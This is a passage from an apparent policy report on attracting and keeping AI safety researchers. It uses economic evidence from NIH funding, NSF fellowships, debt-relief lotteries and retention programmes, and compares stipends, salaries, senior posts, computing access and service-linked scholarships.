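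Students would respond more slowly, and the strongest might not respond. MIT students who were in their first year at the height of the 2008 crisis became about three percentage points more likely to major in science or engineering, while those a year or two ahead showed no such shift. The students who switched had below-average academic records when they arrived. If weaker students were also the ones who responded to a fall in AI hiring, it would mostly deter the weaker machine learning students, and safety research would lose less than the fall in enrolment suggested.

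A long downturn could still do lasting damage. About 35 American universities taught petroleum engineering around 1980, and fewer than half of those programmes survived the oil bust. Machine learning has far more uses than petroleum engineering, so its programmes are unlikely to close on that scale. But a cut in doctoral places in 2027 would reduce the supply of new research leads from the early 2030s, when demand might already have recovered.

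All of this assumes that hiring falls because companies have less money. If it falls because AI systems are doing the engineering, safety organisations will need fewer people for the same tasks, and laid-off engineers will find fewer openings there too.

Russell Johns, who ran the Penn State department, complained that oil companies "take anybody" when prices are high and turn away even the best graduates when prices are low. Safety funders could instead save some money for a downturn, when experienced engineers would be easier to recruit.

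## Other fields: grants, fellowships and loan relief that changed who entered

Governments and universities have tried to change who does socially useful work by spending more on research, paying students better, reserving grants for neglected topics and helping graduates with debt. Economists have evaluated examples of each policy, but none of these evaluations covered safety researchers. How well a policy would work for them depends on why it worked elsewhere.

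### Research spending and scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists can't grow quickly, much of any increase will go to people already doing research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with American wage survey data. Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

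The pattern across occupations supports this explanation. Postrel writes in *rerouting the pork barrel* that the spending also had a big effect on the pay of mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such rise. A general shortage of engineers would presumably have raised pay in both groups. But some of the rise may have had another cause, because a government that pays for more defence research may also buy more aircraft, and the manufacturers would then compete for the same engineers.

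Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme estimated to produce $100 million of extra research would actually produce between $67 million and $77 million. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for firms that get no federal money, so they do less of it.

The federal government could change the pay of a whole profession because it funded a large share of American research. Safety funders couldn't do that for ML engineers, but they could easily do it for experienced alignment researchers. If a foundation gives one nonprofit a large grant for senior hires, other nonprofits may have to match its salaries to keep their staff. Goolsbee's warning therefore applies mainly to employers who recruit from within the safety field.

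### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of basic research in biology. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stayed roughly flat. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses this episode to predict how a similar surge would affect physical scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen also published a shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

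Laboratories quickly took on many more postdocs, with the largest increase among those born abroad. NIH spending grew by 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, which implies that those costs rose by only about a sixth in five years. That was only a little faster than consumer prices, so most of the extra money bought more research. Higher pay didn't absorb more of it, probably in part because laboratories recruited from abroad.

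The results were harder to see. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising after 1999 but didn't accelerate much. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles didn't grow between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget had grown. Papers can take years to appear, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen think a slower increase would probably have achieved more, but acknowledge that this is hard to establish.

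The worst problems came when growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen compare research to a firm that builds factories. The firm invests heavily while it expands, then only needs to replace what wears out. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, a tenth of them leave each year, and funders want 900. If the field grows by 100 a year, employers hire 160 people in the first year, 170 in the second and 180 in the third. In the fourth year they need only 90, half as many as the year before, even though the budget is at its highest level ever.

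If growth were 30 a year over ten years, hiring would rise from 90 to 117 and then fall back to 90. Fewer people would train for jobs that had disappeared by the time they finished.

Biomedical researchers fared worse than the people in this example, because inflation reduced the value of the frozen budget. By 2007 NIH spending was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, and 10.9% below it after adjusting for biomedical research costs. Between 2003 and 2006 NIH kept the real value of each grant but cut the number of new ones by 20%. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals, because they needed a grant to keep their laboratories open. The success rate, which had been stable at about 25% during the doubling, dropped sharply. NIH also cut the number of principal investigators (scientists who lead research groups) in its own laboratories by 9%.

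Scientists were also winning their first grants at older ages, a trend that the doubling of the NIH budget neither caused nor reversed. The average age of scientists winning their first standard NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. The share of these grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend smooth growth and a reserve to support researchers when budgets level off. A safety nonprofit that saved a tenth of a constant income for five years could keep its whole staff for about six months after losing its funder. That is long enough to look for another funder, but not to finish a PhD or most research programmes.

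They also argue that funders should prefer a younger researcher to an equally good older one. A research project teaches the researcher something as well as producing results, and a younger person has longer to use what they learn. In safety research, the shortage of supervisors weighs against this argument, because an experienced researcher may retire sooner but can train several juniors before then.

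### What a larger stipend attracts

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded graduate research fellowships since 1952. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (2005), Freeman, Chang and Chiang used data on more than 200,000 people who applied between 1952 and 2004 to estimate how applicants responded to changes in the value of the stipend and the number of awards.

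Freeman and colleagues estimate that raising the NSF fellowship stipend by 10% attracted 8–10% more applications. The winners' measured skills improved when the stipend rose, but they fell modestly when the NSF gave more awards. There were enough qualified applicants to increase the number of awards considerably without greatly lowering the standard.

NSF now receives nearly 14,000 applications a year for about 2,000 fellowships. If the old relationship between stipends and applications still holds, raising the $37,000 stipend by 10% would attract between 1,100 and 1,400 more applicants. The raise would cost $7.4 million a year for each group of 2,000 fellows. The same money could pay the stipends of 200 more fellows. A higher stipend might persuade some excellent students to choose science over another career, while more fellowships would support students who already want to do research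 but didn't win an award.

The 8–10% is probably too high an estimate of how many more people become scientists. Applying takes much less commitment than a career, and many of the additional applicants may have been going to graduate school anyway and applied because the award had become more attractive. Other influences on students' choices, such as the job market, were also changing at the same time, which further weakens the historical comparison.

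Safety fellowships already have far more applicants per place than the NSF does. MATS made one offer for every 18 applicants for summer 2026, while the NSF made one award for every seven. Many MATS applicants fell well short of its standard, so the ratio exaggerates how many suitable people it turned away. Still, a larger stipend would help MATS mainly if it attracted better applicants, and funding more places would help only if MATS could find mentors for them.

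### Moving trained researchers to a new topic

Many machine learning researchers at universities could switch to alignment. The closest evidence on what it would take to persuade them comes from medicine, where *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when NIH set aside money for particular topics.

Scientists can normally propose whatever research they like to NIH. NIH also publishes requests for applications on subjects it thinks need more attention, and holds a separate competition for each request. Myers compared the text of these requests with scientists' earlier papers. Two documents count as similar if they cover the same topics, and sharing a rare topic counts for more than sharing a common one. The main analysis covers 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering any given competition.

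Scientists responded to the amount of money, but far more to how close the topic was to their previous work. A topic one standard deviation closer raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a pot of money one standard deviation larger. Myers also accounted for the number of competitors each scientist could expect. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), puts the effect of being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic at roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

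Scientists would need about four times the expected funding to be equally happy with a project one standard deviation further from their own work. That is a modest change of topic, as Myers shows with the example of a virologist who has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A more typical one would test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and the virologist would want the fourfold increase to be as happy with it as with the dengue project. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports that an early draft put the price of such a change at an extra $1 million a year.

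When Myers compared grants to the same scientist, those from NIH's special competitions were only about 12–22% larger, not four times as large. That was enough because most entrants didn't have to move far from their existing research. The scientists who pursued these grants also seem to have been more productive, which may have more than offset the cost of persuading people to switch.

The change of topic may not last. According to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein's (2019) account of the draft, many scientists went back to their main interests when the grant ended. A two-year alignment grant could likewise increase alignment research for two years without adding anyone to the field permanently.

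Machine learning researchers can probably switch topics at lower cost than virologists can. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useless for another project, whereas the processors and much of the code for training an image model also work for an alignment experiment. Research grants mostly pay for laboratories and staff, but an engineer can spend a raise on a house, so researchers should respond more to an extra dollar of salary than to an extra dollar of grant money.

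However, moving from computer vision to alignment could be a bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another. The researcher may have to give up a reputation and a network of colleagues, which a grant can't replace. The British government's Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applicants, so many people are willing to try, but some of them may already have been working on closely related problems.

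If Myers's results apply to AI, funders should start with researchers whose work is already close to AI safety, such as those who study why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs. Funders could offer them modest grants that last long enough for them to build a reputation in the new field. Recruiting people whose work is further from safety would take larger grants.

### Loans, waivers and promises to serve

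Graduates with debts may feel that they can't afford an interesting job with low pay. New York University's law school tested a remedy by lottery. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, compared two kinds of financial aid with the same monetary value:

- Some students took out a loan, which the school would repay if they worked in public interest law.
- Others had their tuition paid, but had to reimburse the school if they didn't work in public interest law.

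In both groups, graduates who worked in public interest law ended up paying nothing, while those who chose a corporate law firm had to pay. So a student who cared only about money should have made the same career choice under both plans.

The share of students who went into public interest law was 36–45% higher among those whose tuition was paid than among borrowers. If 30 out of 100 borrowers took such jobs, 41 to 44 out of 100 students with paid tuition would. Field's explanation is that people dislike being in debt, even when someone else has promised to pay it off.

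Applicants who learned the lottery result before enrolling were twice as likely to enrol if they had won the tuition offer. In those years, the offer may have attracted people who were already keener on public interest law, as well as changing what students did afterwards. Either effect helps a funder who wants more people in a field, but only the second adds recruits from among students who would have enrolled anyway.

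Because the school chose recipients at random, this is much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied alumni. But it comes from one law school, and the main result covers which jobs graduates took, not whether they stayed in them.

Rothstein and Rouse, in *Constrained After College*, found that debt also affects job choice outside law. They studied a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid packages with grants in the early 2000s. Comparing students before and after the change, they concluded that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries. The students with grants were also richer, however, because they never had to pay the money back. Field's experiment avoids this problem by keeping the value of the two offers equal.

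Debt relief would reach fewer people in AI than in law. American PhD students in computing usually pay no tuition and receive a stipend, so most of their debt comes from earlier degrees. A conditional waiver would probably matter most to master's students, who often pay their own fees, and to people with large undergraduate loans who are choosing a first job.

The US government's CyberCorps scholarships apply a similar idea to cybersecurity. They cover a student's degree and provide a stipend. In return, the student must work for a government employer for about as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay it.

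Such a programme can easily achieve a high placement rate, because the contract makes any other job expensive for graduates. Suppose 90 out of 100 graduates take government jobs and 45 are still there after five years. If 30 out of 100 similar students would have been in government by then without a scholarship, the lasting gain is 15 people. The government also gets a few years of work from those who leave, which may be worth the money. But neither a placement rate nor a retention rate can show a lasting effect without a comparison group, and no evaluation of CyberCorps seems to provide one.

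### Keeping professors in universities

Since 2017, Canada has tried to keep AI researchers in its universities by funding them as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the programme with AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The chairs give professors dedicated money for research and training students.

It is easy to overestimate how many professors such a programme retains. At the 2021 exit rates in US Census records, about 95 out of 100 AI academics aged 40 or over would still be in higher education five years later without the funding. A programme that kept 95 of 100 chairholders in that age group would therefore have retained no more than would have stayed anyway.

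About 71 out of 100 academics under 40 would remain. If a programme kept 85, it might have retained 14 who would otherwise have left. Even this estimate assumes that the chairs were typical. A programme that picks top researchers may pick the people companies most want to hire, or those most committed to academic life.

No published evaluation seems to have made the obvious comparison between researchers who got a chair and those who narrowly missed one. Such a study would also have to check whether chairholders were spending part of the week at a company, because they could keep their university posts while supervising fewer students.

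Most chairs are not for safety research, so the programme would need an extra condition to produce more of it. Money that keeps a computer vision professor in Toronto helps Canada but not alignment, unless the professor or their students take up the subject.

### Bidding for the same people

Spending more on safety salaries may just raise pay for people already in the field. Suppose a foundation gives a nonprofit $10 million a year to hire 25 people at the middle of METR's salary range. If 20 of them come from other safety teams that can't replace them, the field grows by five people, at a cost of $2 million a year each, about five times the salary.

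The usual reply is that supply responds, given time. Students applied for NSF fellowships in greater numbers when stipends rose, and laboratories hired many more postdocs while the NIH budget doubled. Ryoo and Rosen found that engineering students respond strongly to career prospects. In the funding formula given earlier, the supply elasticity is larger over ten years than over one, so more of each extra dollar eventually pays for additional people.

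Each argument is right about a different group of workers. The supply of people who run experiments can grow fairly quickly, but extra money for research leads will mostly raise their pay unless it attracts more of them from industry or another research field.

The reply also depends on students believing the money will last. A student starting a PhD in 2027 can't tell from a large one-off donation whether safety jobs will exist in 2032. Biologists who trained during the NIH doubling responded to the money as economists would expect, but many finished when it was running out. If AI takes over a large part of research before new students graduate, the slow increase in researchers will also be worth less.

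Funders could reduce the bidding by paying nonprofits extra for hires from outside safety research. Some hires would be hard to classify, since people often move between safety and other work within a lab. But a nonprofit that recruits an engineer from a bank would qualify, because it adds someone to the field.

### Five options for safety research

| Option | Whom it reaches | How soon | Best evidence |
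|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stipends | PhD students and fellows | More applicants within a year, new research leads after four to six | NSF fellowships, where applications rose with pay |
| Higher nonprofit and government pay | Graduates, engineers and senior staff | Months | Research spending that raised scientists' pay |
| Senior posts | Experienced researchers, then the juniors they supervise | Months to hire, years to train others | Indirect, from professors' departures and a survey on grants |
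| Public computing power | PhD students, academics and nonprofits | Months, if the machines exist | No evaluation of its effect on careers |
| Service-linked scholarships | Mostly bachelor's and master's students | Two to five years | A lottery among law students |

Doubling the NSF's $37,000 stipend would still leave a student about $103,000 a year below the salary in a typical AI job posting. For 100 students over five years, it would cost an extra $18.5 million, enough to pay another 100 students at the old rate. Funding more places seems better where good applicants can't find funding, as the fall in PhD admissions in 2025 suggests is happening. A higher stipend makes more sense for people with children or debts, who may not apply at $37,000.

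Raising salaries works fastest, but the benefit depends on how much the employer already pays. METR pays nearly as much as the labs, so another raise would probably attract many people from other safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute pays far less. An extra £50,000 for each of the 50 people McAleese counted there would cost £2.5 million a year before taxes and pensions. It would bring the institute's top salary to about $250,000, the bottom of OpenAI's salary range for monitoring models' reasoning. Some recruits would still come from nonprofits, but the institute could also compete for engineers who currently can't afford to consider working there.

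The main reason to create senior posts is the shortage of supervisors. A research lead hired from a product team also lets the field take on more juniors, whereas hiring a similar lead from another safety group could leave the juniors there without a supervisor. Gofman and Jin's evidence that losing tenured professors affected later students is consistent with this, although it concerned start-ups.

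Permanent posts may also change what people work on. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative group of American academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Someone whose job ends in two years needs results by then, even if the grant lasts five. A permanent post with a long grant might therefore suit a risky interpretability project better than either would alone. Because the grants were hypothetical, actual behaviour could differ.

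Providing computing power addresses a different reason for leaving universities, and it reduces the cost of switching topics that Myers describes. MATS allows each of its technical fellows $16,000 of computing a month, and at that rate 100 researchers could use $19 million worth in a year. A public cluster open to everyone would mostly serve other kinds of AI research, because far more people do it. Reserving time on it for safety projects would solve that problem but wouldn't give anyone access to a frontier lab's unreleased models.

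Service-linked scholarships have the best-designed evaluation but perhaps the narrowest use. Someone would have to define which jobs count. If alignment teams at frontier labs qualified, public money would train staff for some of the richest employers in the world. Restricting the scholarships to government jobs could exclude many foreign students. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that the National Security Agency and some defence laboratories hire only American citizens for critical research, and many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad.

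The scholarship also depends on qualifying jobs being available. A graduate who couldn't find one would owe money through no fault of their own, and fear of that could deter the debt-averse students the policy is meant to attract. A funder could agree to cancel the debt of anyone who had searched seriously. It could also allocate some places by lottery, as the law school did, then check five years later how many people in each group were doing safety research.
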